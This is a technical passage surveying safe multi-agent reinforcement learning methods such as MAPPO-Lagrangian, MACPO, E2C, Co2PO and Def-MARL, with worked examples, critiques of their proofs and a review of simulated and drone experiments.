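An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 has a score of $2 - 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$ when $\lambda = 0.5$, so the agent learns to take it more often. When $\lambda = 0.78$, the score falls to $2 - 0.78 \times 3 = -0.34$, and the agent learns to avoid it.

MAPPO-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,[(1-\gamma)(\hat J_c - d) + \hat L_c]\big\}.$$

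Here $\hat J_c$ is the estimated harm cost under the old policy, $d$ is the budget, $\hat L_c$ is the estimated change in harm due to the agent's new policy, and $\eta$ is the multiplier's learning rate. Suppose the estimated harm is 30, the budget is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\hat L_c$ is zero. The bracket then equals $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$. Gu and colleagues make five adjustments per round, so $\lambda$ rises by $\eta$ in each round. To rise from 0.78 to 1.78, $\lambda$ would need 1,000 rounds with $\eta = 0.001$ and ten with $\eta = 0.1$.

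According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy exceed its budget, and one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious. One remedy, from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, borrows from industrial controllers. Their multiplier responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, as well as to the excess accumulated so far, which reduces overshooting.

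### The guarantee for every round

The duality theorem discussed earlier concerns only the final policy. Gu and colleagues state a stronger result for an idealised version of their method: in every round of training, the expected return never falls and no agent exceeds its budget. The result assumes that

- the first joint policy already meets every budget;
- the algorithm knows all advantages exactly, in every state;
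- agents choose their actions on the basis of the full state;
- the trust region limits the largest KL divergence in any state, not the average;
- an agent's cost at each step depends only on the state and its own action.

The safety half rests on a bound. If the team moves from joint policy $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$, agent $i$'s expected harm satisfies

$$J_c^i(\bar\pi) \le J_c^i(\pi) + L_c^i(\bar\pi^i) + \nu \sum_h D^{\max}_{KL}(\pi^h, \bar\pi^h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

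where $A_c^i$ is the agent's cost advantage and $L_c^i$ is the expected cost advantage of its new policy.

This permits only tiny steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the largest cost advantage is 1, $\nu$ is 39,600. For an agent 1 under its budget, with $L_c^i$ at zero, the team's total KL divergence could then be at most about 0.000025. In their main experiments, Gu and colleagues allowed each agent an average KL divergence of 0.0065, about 260 times that total.

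The bound is also false as stated. Suppose robot A is parked at a charger beneath a rack, and its harm cost is 1 if the rack falls on it. Only B can bring the rack down, by driving past too fast. A's actions don't affect whether the rack falls, so all of A's cost advantages are zero, and so are $L_c^i$ and $\nu$. According to the bound, A's expected harm then cannot rise, even if B learns to drive fast enough to bring the rack down. The proof goes wrong where it replaces the effect of the joint action on A's future harm with the effect of A's own action. A corrected proof would have to count how each agent's new policy affects every other agent's harm, as the proof already does for the shared reward.

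Moving from theory to neural networks weakens the guarantee further. In the theory, an agent can choose a different action for every state, but a robot that cannot see past a shelf must choose the same speed whether or not another robot is coming. It may still stay within its harm budget on average, but often only by driving slowly in both cases.

Sampling adds another source of error. Gu and colleagues used batches of 16 episodes in their main experiments. A team that has an accident in one episode out of ten would have none in about 19% of such batches, and those batches would contain no evidence that its behavior needs to change. Zheng and colleagues conclude that MACPO has no safety guarantee for individual episodes because of sampling error, local approximations and an incomplete search for the step size. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise says that MAPPO-Lagrangian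 does not guarantee hard constraints.

### The first experiments

Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms in 2021 on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks they built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. In most of these tasks, the team is a single simulated robot, and a different agent controls each group of joints. An ant-like robot runs along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in which it topples over or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall. A two-legged "half-cheetah" must stay at least 9 metres from a moving obstacle.

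Across five random seeds, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian soon brought harm close to zero, even when the starting policies were unsafe, a case the theorem does not cover. IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which have no constraints, kept exceeding the limits, though HAPPO earned the most reward on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the difficult ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO.

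These results showed that a budget could work with neural networks and continuous movements, but they are weak evidence about separate robots. Two groups of joints in one body share nearly all the consequences of a fall, while two delivery robots can be in different aisles with different things at risk.

### One budget for the team or one for each agent

A collision involves at least two robots, so a single budget for the team is a natural choice. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) compared this with individual budgets, where each agent has its own multiplier and estimates harm from local information. The team budget uses one multiplier and a critic that estimates harm from everyone's observations and actions. To keep the comparison fair, they set each individual budget to an equal share of the team's.

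A team budget allows more ways to divide the risk than equal individual budgets do. Suppose the team may cause an average of 0.1 collisions per shift, and A's route is much busier than B's. A team budget allows a plan in which A causes 0.08 and B causes 0.02. Individual budgets of 0.05 have the same total but rule out this plan, so the team may lose deliveries on A's route. But a team budget would also let A cause all the harm, which matters if different people use the two routes.

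The joint critic takes the robots' combined actions as input, so it can learn that "enter" is dangerous only when the other robot enters too. But this input grows with the size of the team, which adds computation, whereas an individual estimator's input need not grow. Aydeniz and colleagues also derive a version of the earlier bound for team budgets. It has a similar gap, because it counts the direct effect of only one agent's new policy.

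### Why a budget discourages exploration

Early in training, agents act almost at random and collide often, so the multiplier rises. The easiest way to reduce collisions is to stand still, but agents that do this never discover behaviour that needs several of them at once, such as three robots reaching the same place together. As a result, they never find the reward that would make moving worthwhile.

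A common way to encourage exploration is a bonus for policy entropy, the randomness in the choice of actions. Aydeniz and colleagues argue that this is counterproductive under a tight budget because random movements near a teammate cause collisions, the collisions raise the multiplier, and the agents retreat further from the task.

Their method, E2C, instead rewards agents for observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode. For simple sensors, an observation that has occurred $n$ times earns $1/n$. For richer sensors, the bonus is $\log(1+D)$, where $D$ is the distance to the $k$-th closest earlier observation, with $k$ set to 5 or 10. A robot that stays put keeps seeing the same thing and earns less and less. It can earn more by moving along a safe, predictable path, without taking random actions.

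Each agent earns the bonus separately, so two rovers that inspect the same crater both get the bonus. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) discusses rewarding variety in the team's joint observations instead, but notes that this makes it hard to work out how much each agent contributed.

### What E2C achieved

In the first set of tests, simulated rovers had to observe points of interest without colliding. A point counted only if a required number of rovers observed it together, and the reward came at the end of the episode. Aydeniz and colleagues ran each method ten times. In teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO while causing about half the harm. The team budget did better than individual budgets as the number of rovers grew.

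Budgets in those tests were loose, at 20 to 75 per team in episodes of at most 80 steps. A test with six rovers, two needed at each point, and a budget of only 2 was more informative. Constrained MAPPO with an entropy bonus did worst. Without the bonus, constrained MAPPO had the least harm of any method, slightly less than E2C, but it earned much less reward than E2C because it did not learn to cooperate.

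The particle tests placed three cooperating agents in a simple two-dimensional world with an opponent that was also learning. When the team had to reach a landmark that the opponent also wanted, all the constrained methods ended up performing about equally well, but E2C with a team budget took about half as many steps as constrained MAPPO to reach that level. In a second task, the agents had to reach a landmark while the opponent pushed them away, and in a third, they had to catch a faster opponent. In these two tasks, constrained MAPPO often failed because it learned to avoid collisions by not moving. E2C learned both tasks with few collisions, and there was no clear difference between team and individual budgets.

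E2C also earned more reward with less harm than the constrained baselines on the ant and half-cheetah. Aydeniz and colleagues tested only the team budget on these robots because they considered the two kinds of budget equivalent for agents that share a body.

E2C matched unconstrained MAPPO, but the budget may still have reduced its reward, because E2C had a novelty bonus and MAPPO did not. If the bonus helps with exploration, a team with the bonus and no budget might have scored higher than either, and Aydeniz and colleagues did not test that combination. In the particle tasks, they trained the cooperating agents on the bonus alone. That worked, but it would presumably fail in tasks where seeing new things does not help.

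### Budgets with local observations

In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) object that MACPO does not account for local observations and can recover from violating only one constraint. Their method, SS-MARL, lets each agent exchange messages with neighbours within a fixed radius. As in DGPPO, a graph neural network combines the messages and relays information between agents that are not direct neighbours. A memory network then keeps track of earlier observations.

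SS-MARL also extends MACPO's recovery step to several budgets. The step gives no weight to budgets that the agent meets and weights each of the others in proportion to the exponential of its excess. If an agent exceeds one budget by 1 and another by 2, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. The experiments counted only collisions as harm, so they did not test this extension.

In the main test, agents had to reach their own goals among obstacles, with a budget of one collision per agent per episode. The table shows how often all agents arrived, with collisions per agent in brackets. The collision figures are based on the assumption that the published costs are team totals, which fits the paper's statement that SS-MARL met its budget with nine agents.

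| Method | 3 agents | 6 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-MARL | 100% (0.7) | 93% (0.7) | 3% (0.8) |
| InforMARL (collision penalty) | 98% (1.3) | 52% (1.9) | 0% (1.6) |
| MACPO | 87% (2.6) | 0% (3.9) | 0% (4.2) |
| MAPPO (collision penalty) | 96% (3.5) | 6% (2.3) | 0% (4.2) |

MACPO went over its own budget in every column, even though it had access to global information. SS-MARL stayed within the budget throughout, but with nine agents it almost never finished the task.

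Training with fewer agents worked better. Policies that Du and colleagues trained with three agents succeeded in over 90% of runs with up to 96 agents, with fewer than five collisions per agent. Those episodes were twice as long, so the extra time may explain part of the improvement. Five collisions in a double-length episode would still exceed the original budget, so it is clearer that the policies could still reach their goals than that they stayed within the budget.

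In another test, with two agents and two obstacles, lowering the budget from 6 to 1 led the agents to take longer, safer paths instead of short ones close to the obstacles. Du and colleagues also ran their policy on three and then six miniature vehicles, without collisions. A motion-capture system supplied the vehicles' positions, so these runs did not test onboard sensing.

### Messages when danger is near

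In *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026), each agent uses its own observation to predict the probability that it will incur harm within the next few steps. If this probability is above a threshold, the agent writes to a shared memory called a blackboard. The entry contains a summary of the agent's state, its intended movement, a signal that it will give way, and the predicted risk. Other agents read up to three entries before they act. The threshold adjusts automatically so that agents write about 5% of the time. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the harm budget, as usual.

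The tests used seven tasks with a harm budget of 25, three million training steps and three seeds. Four of the tasks limited the speed of a simulated ant or half-cheetah whose joints were divided among the agents. Co2PO's best return within the budget averaged 1,709, about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's 1,593.

Co2PO caused much more harm than MAPPO-Lagrangian during training. Its average cost on these four tasks peaked at 126 to 154, compared with 3 or 4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Between 29 and 45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded the budget, while none of MAPPO-Lagrangian's did. Patel and Truong describe the violations as confined to early training, but they report that Co2PO took between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the 3 million steps to become compliant. These violations may be acceptable when training in a simulator, and Co2PO's final average cost of 12.3 was within the budget.

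The other three tasks are closer to the warehouse, because separate robots share a space and move towards goals. In the easiest version, no method caused any harm, so it doesn't test safety. HAPPO, which has no constraint, got the highest reward in that version. In the two harder versions, every method exceeded the harm budget in every evaluation episode. Co2PO finished with average harm of 79 and 71, about three times the budget.

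Patel and Truong also tested the method with parts removed or changed. Without the blackboard, the best return within the budget fell from 2,054 to 1,907 on one half-cheetah task and from 1,468 to 1,365 on one ant task, almost the same as MAPPO-Lagrangian. When agents wrote at every step, the returns were 1,915 and 1,284, about the same as without the blackboard on the first task and lower on the second. With an untrained danger predictor, the return on the ant task fell to 566 and the final cost rose above the budget.

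### A baseline with a nearly fixed price

MAPPO-Lagrangian appears as a baseline in most of this work, often as an example of an overcautious method. Its behaviour depends heavily on two settings, and published versions disagree about both:

| Source of the settings | Starting multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, paper | 0.78 | 0.001 |
| Official code, according to Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.0000001 |
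| *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) | 0.00001 | 0.78 |
| Patel and Truong | 0.78 | 0.00001 |
| Aydeniz and colleagues | 1 | 0.05 |

Patel and Truong list the same two numbers as the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium*, but in opposite places, so one of the two sources has probably swapped the labels. The pseudocode by Gu and colleagues adds to the confusion by resetting the multiplier to zero whenever an agent begins its update. In the earlier example, the multiplier would then reach only 0.001 before the next reset, so harm would have almost no effect on the update.

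At the official code's rate of $10^{-7}$, the multiplier would rise only from 0.78 to 0.7801 in 1,000 rounds for a team that is 20 over its budget. The algorithm then effectively applies a fixed penalty, which someone has to set correctly in advance. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* says MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids sensitivity to the starting multiplier, but that can be true only if the multiplier changes appreciably during training.

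Zhang and colleagues tested this sensitivity using three seeds and the same type of network for every method. In one task, three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. With a starting multiplier of 1, the team left one agent behind. With 5, the agents ignored the goals. A learning rate of 0.003, the lowest at which the algorithm did not disregard safety, made training less stable. However, they allowed no violations, so the multiplier could only rise. Their results therefore do not show how MAPPO-Lagrangian would perform with a positive budget and a well-chosen rate.

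The same problem affects the comparison with Co2PO. MAPPO-Lagrangian finished the speed tasks with an average cost of 1.5 out of a permitted 25. A working multiplier would have fallen and let the agents take more risk. But with Patel and Truong's listed settings, the formula above lowers the multiplier by roughly 0.00001 per adjustment, so even 3,000 adjustments would take it only from 0.78 to about 0.75. Co2PO started at 0.1 with a multiplier rate 50 times higher, and its policy networks also learned more than five times as fast. Patel and Truong kept the benchmark's standard settings for the baselines to avoid unfair retuning, but this left only their own method with a responsive multiplier. The test without the blackboard is better evidence that messages help, because it changed only that part.

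The number of training runs also matters, because many test episodes can measure one trained policy precisely but cannot show whether another run would produce an equally safe one. Aydeniz and colleagues used ten runs, Gu and colleagues five, and Patel and Truong three. Du and colleagues averaged over 100 test episodes but did not state how many times they trained. On one ant task, Co2PO's final return was 1,308 (standard deviation 121 across runs) and MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 1,253 (standard deviation 103). With three runs each, that difference is too small to establish which method has the higher return on this task, although Co2PO was ahead on all four speed tasks.

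## Training for zero violations, in simulation and on drones

A Lagrange multiplier can settle when the harm budget is positive, because it falls whenever the team stays under the budget. If the budget is zero, the team can meet it but never go below it, so the multiplier never falls. Zhang and colleagues avoid multipliers in Def-MARL, a training method they tested in simulation and on small drones.

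### Why the multiplier never falls

To write a zero-violation constraint as a budget, let the harm cost at each step be $\max\{0, h(x)\}$, where $h$ is positive in unsafe states, and require a total of zero. The Lagrangian method then minimises

$$J(\pi) + \lambda \sum_k \max\{0, h(x_k)\},$$

where $J$ is the task cost (lower is better). After each round, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the sum, which cannot be negative.

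This would be harmless at the warehouse crossing if training were exact. Once the multiplier passes 15, both robots drive slowly, the collisions stop and the multiplier stops rising. But neural networks seldom reach exactly zero violations in training, partly because the agents keep trying random actions. Even a team that collides in one episode in 100 still pushes the multiplier up. Early collisions also raise the multiplier permanently. If an untrained team averages a harm of 5 for its first 1,000 rounds and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.1, the multiplier reaches 500 and never comes back down, even if 15 would have been enough.

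A high multiplier $\lambda$ makes training unstable because the policy updates after a violation grow in proportion to $\lambda$. Dividing the whole expression by $1+\lambda$ keeps the updates small, but So and Fan (2023) point out in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the task then has almost no weight.

Zhang and colleagues observed the problem in a task where three agents had to reach assigned goals. This time they limited the worst violation instead of the total, and tried multiplier learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The multiplier kept rising. The lowest rate produced an unsafe policy, while the other two made training unstable and led to a much higher task cost than Def-MARL's.

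Other possible remedies have so far been tested only on single agents. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. The penalty dampens the oscillations because it acts immediately, whereas a multiplier takes many rounds to respond. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) compares different harm costs. With a cost of 1 for every step towards a hazard, a Lagrangian method came close to zero violations. A cost based on the change in distance did not work because it could be negative, so a total of zero no longer ruled out violations.

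### A bound on cost instead of a price on harm

Def-MARL starts from the original problem: minimise the task cost $J(\pi)$ subject to $h(\pi) \le 0$, where $h(\pi)$ is the worst value of $h$ in the whole episode. Now add a number $z$ as an upper bound on the task cost, and minimise that instead:

$$\min_{\pi, z} z \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\pi) \le 0, \quad J(\pi) \le z.$$

The solution is the same, because the lowest possible $z$ for any safe policy is its cost. Both constraints hold exactly when the larger of $h(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)-z$ is at most zero, so the problem becomes

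$$\min_z z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi \max\{h(\pi),\ J(\pi)-z\} \le 0.$$

This is the epigraph form, named after the region on and above the graph of a function. The inner problem is to find the best policy for a given $z$. It has no constraints, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it with small changes. The outer problem is to find the smallest $z$ for which the inner result is at most zero.

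The crossing shows how this works. Suppose that every shift goes the same way, that the task cost is the number of deliveries lost compared with fast driving, and that $h$ is how many metres closer than permitted the robots come. Let $h$ be 0.5 if both drive fast, −0.5 if both drive slowly and 1 if their speeds differ. The larger of the two terms is then:

| Bound $z$ | Both fast | Both slow | One of each |
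|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

At bounds of 0 and 2, the lowest value is 0.5, so no plan is both safe and within the bound. At a bound of 3, slow driving reaches 0, so it is the answer, though it gives up three deliveries. Measuring distances in centimetres would change the values in the table but not this answer, whereas the right penalty depends on the units.

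So and Fan, who developed the method for single robots, describe $z$ as a cost budget. A large $z$ makes the policy more cautious, because $J-z$ is then so low that only safety matters, while a small $z$ makes the policy concentrate on the task. Because $z$ is subtracted from the cost and does not multiply any term, a large $z$ does not make the policy updates larger.

Like a penalty, the epigraph form discourages one robot from slowing down alone. At a bound of 3, doing so would raise the value from 0.5 to 1. Def-MARL trains one network that all agents share, which lets them change together, but Zhang and colleagues show convergence only to a locally optimal policy.

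### How each agent finds its own bound

During training, each episode starts with a random bound $z$, and the algorithm subtracts each step's task cost from it. If $z$ is 3 and the next step has a task cost of 0.5, the remaining bound is 2.5. The policy takes the current bound as an extra input, so a single network learns a range of behaviours from bold to cautious. Two other networks predict the team's total task cost and each agent's worst future violation.

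The network that predicts the task cost needs the full state, so it is unavailable during execution. Each agent instead searches for the smallest bound at which it expects to stay safe:

$$z_i = \min\{z : V_i^h(o_i; z) \le 0\},$$

where $V_i^h$ is the predicted worst violation for agent $i$, given its observation $o_i$ and the policy for that bound. The agents exchange these numbers and all use the highest. They repeat the search at every step.

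Suppose robot A is close to a shelf. Its predicted violation is 0.05 at $z=2$ and −0.10 at $z=3$, so the line between these points crosses zero at about $z=2.33$. Robot B is in an open aisle and is predicted to be safe at $z=0.8$. After the exchange, both use 2.33, so B also drives cautiously. At $z=0.8$, B might not leave A enough room.

A theorem in the paper says that the highest of the individual bounds solves the team's outer problem. The proof has a gap, as a constructed example with three plans shows:

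| Plan | Task cost | A's worst violation | B's worst violation | Best plan when $z$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | below 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | between 1 and 11 |
| 3 | 12 | −1 | −1 | above 11 |

A is safe under plan 1, so it reports the lowest bound available. B reports a bound just above 1. The agents use the higher bound, which selects plan 2. That plan is unsafe for A, although plan 3 is safe for both. The proof shows that raising $z$ cannot worsen the team's worst violation, but then assumes the same for each agent separately. This table also violates the theorem's condition that different bounds give different costs, but the same failure can occur when the cost rises smoothly with the bound. Searching again at every step may let A correct the error if it still has time.

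Prediction errors are another risk, so Zhang and colleagues build in a safety margin. They shift $h$ so that it is at least 0.5 in every unsafe state and at most −0.5 in every safe one. An agent then accepts a bound only if its predicted violation is at most $-\xi$, where $\xi$ is usually 0.4.

### Eight simulated tasks

The simulations covered six tasks with particles and two with running robots. Three particle agents had to reach assigned goals, divide unassigned goals among themselves, form a circle, form a line, pass through a corridor, or spread out around a large obstacle without losing contact. In the robot tasks, agents that each controlled three joints had to make one half-cheetah or two coupled half-cheetahs run fast without hitting a moving wall.

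The baselines were InforMARL with three sizes of collision penalty and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three multiplier settings. Zhang and colleagues trained every method with three random seeds and tested the policies from 32 starting conditions. In all eight tasks, Def-MARL came closest to combining low cost with full safety. It was about as safe as the most conservative baselines and performed the tasks about as well as the least conservative ones, while no single baseline setting did well on every task.

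In the corridor task, a badly chosen penalty can change what the team is trying to do. With the smallest penalty, the InforMARL teams left one agent behind, and with the largest, they ignored the goals. The MAPPO-Lagrangian teams failed in the same two ways. With Def-MARL, all three agents got through the corridor and covered every goal.

Def-MARL did not achieve zero violations in these tests. Its lowest safety rate in the six particle tasks was 97.9%, meaning that 6 of the 288 agents tested became unsafe at some point. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee requires optimal policies and predictions, which training does not produce. They also leave out noise, disturbances and communication delays.

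They report using the same settings in every task, but they chose the range of training values for $z$ separately for each one. For the half-cheetahs, they set the upper limit by training unconstrained teams and doubling the highest cost those teams incurred. In one task, multiplying the upper limit by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference. But at a quarter of the original limit, the safety rate fell from 99.0% to 93.8%, and at twice the limit, the task cost rose from 0.162 to 0.228.

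### What the safety margin costs

A test on the line task, in which only $\xi$ changed, gives a direct measure of the trade-off between safety and performance:

| Safety margin $\xi$ | Safety rate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.127 |

Going from no margin to the full margin removed every observed violation and raised the task cost by about 25%. The step from 98.6% to 100% safety alone raised the cost by nearly 9%. A designer can choose the margin after training, because $\xi$ affects only the search for $z$.

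### Leaving out the exchange of bounds

The main results came from agents that did not exchange their bounds. In a direct comparison on the six particle tasks, exchanging bounds changed the safety rate by at most about one percentage point in either direction. It also slightly raised the cost in every task, as expected if the most cautious agent sets the bound for everyone.

The exchange may matter more in large teams. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with eight agents and tested it with up to 512 at the same density. With 512 agents, the safety rate was 99.5% without the exchange and 99.9% with it. That means two or three unsafe agents per run without the exchange, and about one every two runs with it. If agents failed independently, only about 8% of runs at 99.5% would be free of violations.

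In these tests, the agents still received information from neighbours within a radius of 0.5, and other agents could relay it further. Only the exchange of $z$ was missing, so the tests do not show that agents can manage without communication.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, argue that the method's random values of $z$ add noise to training, and that searching for $z$ at every step takes time that a fast-moving robot may not have. Their own method calculates the best $z$ during training from the predicted cost and violation. The final policy does not take $z$ as an input, so the agents do not need to search for it during execution.

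In their simulations, this method had nearly the lowest cost and the fewest violations in every scenario, while an adapted version of the earlier epigraph method often got stuck on poor policies. Wang and colleagues changed how all the baselines train to use them in continuous time, so the comparison does not test Def-MARL directly. In another experiment, setting $z$ too low greatly increased violations and lowered the cost only slightly, while setting it too high reduced violations but raised the cost.

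### The drone trials

Zhang and colleagues then used Def-MARL to fly Crazyflie drones, and compared it with centralised and decentralised versions of model predictive control. Model predictive control uses a model of the drones' motion to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. One planner chose the actions of all the drones in the centralised version, while in the decentralised version each drone planned for itself and assumed that the others would keep their current velocity.

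In the corridor task, three drones had to pass through a narrow gap and cover three goals. Each method flew from 16 random starting conditions:

| Method | Goals assigned in advance | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Def-MARL | No | 16 (100%) |
| Centralised predictive control | No | 0 (0%) |
| Centralised predictive control | Yes | 14 (87.5%) |
| Decentralised predictive control | Yes | 10 (62.5%) |

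The centralised planner scored zero typically because only the drone closest to the goals moved towards them while the others stayed on the far side of the corridor, not because its drones crashed. Assigning the goals in advance mostly solved this. The decentralised planner had a safety problem, because its drones entered each other's safety zones when a neighbour moved unexpectedly. The zones were larger than the drones, so the drones did not collide, but after that the planner could find no valid plan and the drones failed to reach their goals.

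With 16 successes in 16 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 17% at 95% confidence. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of 16 independent successes is $(1-p)^{16}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 17%. The lead over the centralised planner with assigned goals could easily be due to chance. If the two methods were equally reliable, both failures in their 32 combined runs would be the planner's about 24% of the time.

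Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones in the same space, but nine runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 28%.

In the other task, two drones had to keep a third in view as it flew a figure of eight around obstacles, without getting too close to it. Over 16 runs, the target was out of both drones' sight for an average of 86 time steps with Def-MARL, 206 with centralised control and 251 with decentralised control. All drones stayed safe in every run with Def-MARL and with centralised control, but in only 7 runs with decentralised control. The Def-MARL drones had learned to wait on opposite sides of an obstacle and take turns watching the target, while the decentralised drones both chased it.

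The flights show that the policies can cope with real motors and air currents. Like the GCBF+ flights, these flights are weaker evidence about limited sensing and communication, because a laptop ran all the policies and gave each one the information its drone should have had. The trials included no other learning method, so they do not show that the epigraph form caused the success.

### Learning from a safety filter

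Def-MARL's agents have to make mistakes in a simulator before they learn to avoid them. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) presents a method that avoids collisions even during training. A central filter based on control barrier functions corrects the team's actions while the agents learn. After training, the agents fly without the filter or communication.

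Simply removing the filter after training is dangerous. If a robot proposes to drive into a wall and the filter steers it away, an ordinary learning algorithm attributes the good outcome to the robot's proposal. The training data also contain few near-collisions, so the robot doesn't learn how to handle them. In the hardest simulated setting, a standard method trained with the filter collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed.

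Gadipudi and colleagues therefore learn only from the corrected actions that the robots took. They also generate artificial near-collisions, use the filter to compute the right action in each, and train the policy to copy it. With local sensing, the policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three agents. Each of the six settings had only 300 episodes, so the collision rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 1%. In the hardest setting, 93.4% of agents reached their goals, close to the 95% that the filter achieved on its own.

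They prove that small copying errors do not build up over time for robots that can set their velocity directly. Suppose the safety margin is 0.1 metres and the barrier condition lets a robot use up its remaining distance at a rate of 2 per second. The robots will not collide as long as they never approach more than $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ metres per second faster than the condition allows. The guarantee is much weaker for robots with momentum, so the evidence for these comes mainly from experiments.

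Policies trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With 20 agents and random routes, 3.3% of episodes contained a collision. In 17 of 18 flights with three or five Crazyflie drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. One failure in 18 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24%. As in the Def-MARL trials, an external system supplied the positions and a ground computer ran the policies.

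### Equilibrium under a shared safety rule

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) also requires safety at every step, but proves a different kind of result, convergence to a generalised Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no agent can improve the team's return by changing only its own policy, unless it breaks the shared safety rule. The equilibrium is "generalised" because the policies open to each agent depend on the other agents' policies.

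Each agent has a safety policy, which ignores the task, and a task policy. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. For every state, calculate the worst safety margin that would follow if all agents used their safety policies. The states with a margin of at least zero form the safe set.
2. Let the agents take turns to change their safety policies so that the margin grows.
3. Outside the safe set, copy the safety policies into the task policies.
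4. Inside the safe set, let the agents take turns to choose the action with the highest expected return, among those that keep the team in the safe set given the others' current actions.

An agent always has a permitted action in step 4, because the current joint action is already safe and the agent can keep its part of that action. Taking turns also reduces computation. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state, but the algorithm considers only 50 individual actions per round of turns.

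The drawback is that the team may settle on a poor equilibrium. If both safety policies at the crossing start with fast driving, neither can improve by changing alone, so the algorithm finds no safe set. It does identify and keep a safe plan when both start with slow driving. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the result depends on the starting policies and the order of updates, and that finding the largest safe set would require a search over joint actions.

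The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, exact calculations and agents that observe the full state. The last assumption excludes the crossing with shelves. For larger problems, Li and Azizan use a neural-network version, MADAC, which lacks the strict guarantee. MADAC enforces the safety condition with a Lagrange multiplier, but this one can fall when the safety margin is comfortable, because the algorithm does not cut the margin off at zero. However, each agent has one multiplier for all states, so wide margins in some states can still offset violations in others.

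Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated robots, dividing each robot's joints among agents in two ways and using five random seeds. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations by the end of training. On the ant-like robot, it earned about as much as a method with no safety constraint. However, it heavily violated the half-cheetah's speed limit early in training. Li and Azizan did not test it on teams of separate robots or on hardware.

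## Experiments on limited and unreliable communication

The drone trials of GCBF+ and Def-MARL did not test radio links between robots. Many researchers have tested how teams cope with limited bandwidth, limited range, delay and message loss, but most report only the return. A low return can mean that robots worked slowly or that they collided, so return alone is a poor measure of safety. Fewer studies measured collisions, safety interventions or harm costs.

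### How agents learn what to send

An engineer can fix the content of messages in advance, for example as position and speed. Agents can also learn what to send, but learning this by trial and error is slow. Suppose robot A sends a 1 whenever it is about to enter a crossing. The signal is useless until robot B learns to wait when it receives a 1, and B cannot learn this until A sends the signal consistently. Foerster and colleagues tried trial-and-error learning in a method called RIAL, in which each agent chooses messages the same way it chooses actions.

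Their alternative, DIAL, joins the agents' neural networks during training, so that agent A's output feeds directly into agent B's network. The algorithm measures B's error and works out how a slightly different message would have reduced it. It then works backwards through A's network, adjusting the weights to change the message in that direction. This requires messages that vary continuously, because a signal that is either 0 or 1 cannot change slightly.

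After training, agent A sends a 1 if its output is positive and a 0 otherwise. To prepare for this, the algorithm adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every output during training. The noise pushes an output of 1 below zero about 31% of the time, but an output of 6 only about 0.1% of the time. Training therefore encourages agents to produce outputs far from zero, which lose little information when converted to a 0 or a 1.

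Later methods try to reduce traffic. *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020) starts from a result in communication theory that a channel with bandwidth $B$ and $K$ signal levels carries at most $2B\log_2 K$ bits per second. A 1,000-hertz channel with four levels can carry 4,000 bits per second, enough for 100 messages of 40 bits each. A team that exceeds the limit has to send fewer or smaller messages.

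Gating reduces the number of messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes a scheme in which an agent broadcasts only if its message has changed substantially or a fixed period has passed since its last broadcast. Receivers reuse the last message until that period runs out, then mark it as invalid. But each remaining message matters more. If the network loses a message that reports a change, the sender may send nothing more and its teammates will act on the old content until the period ends.

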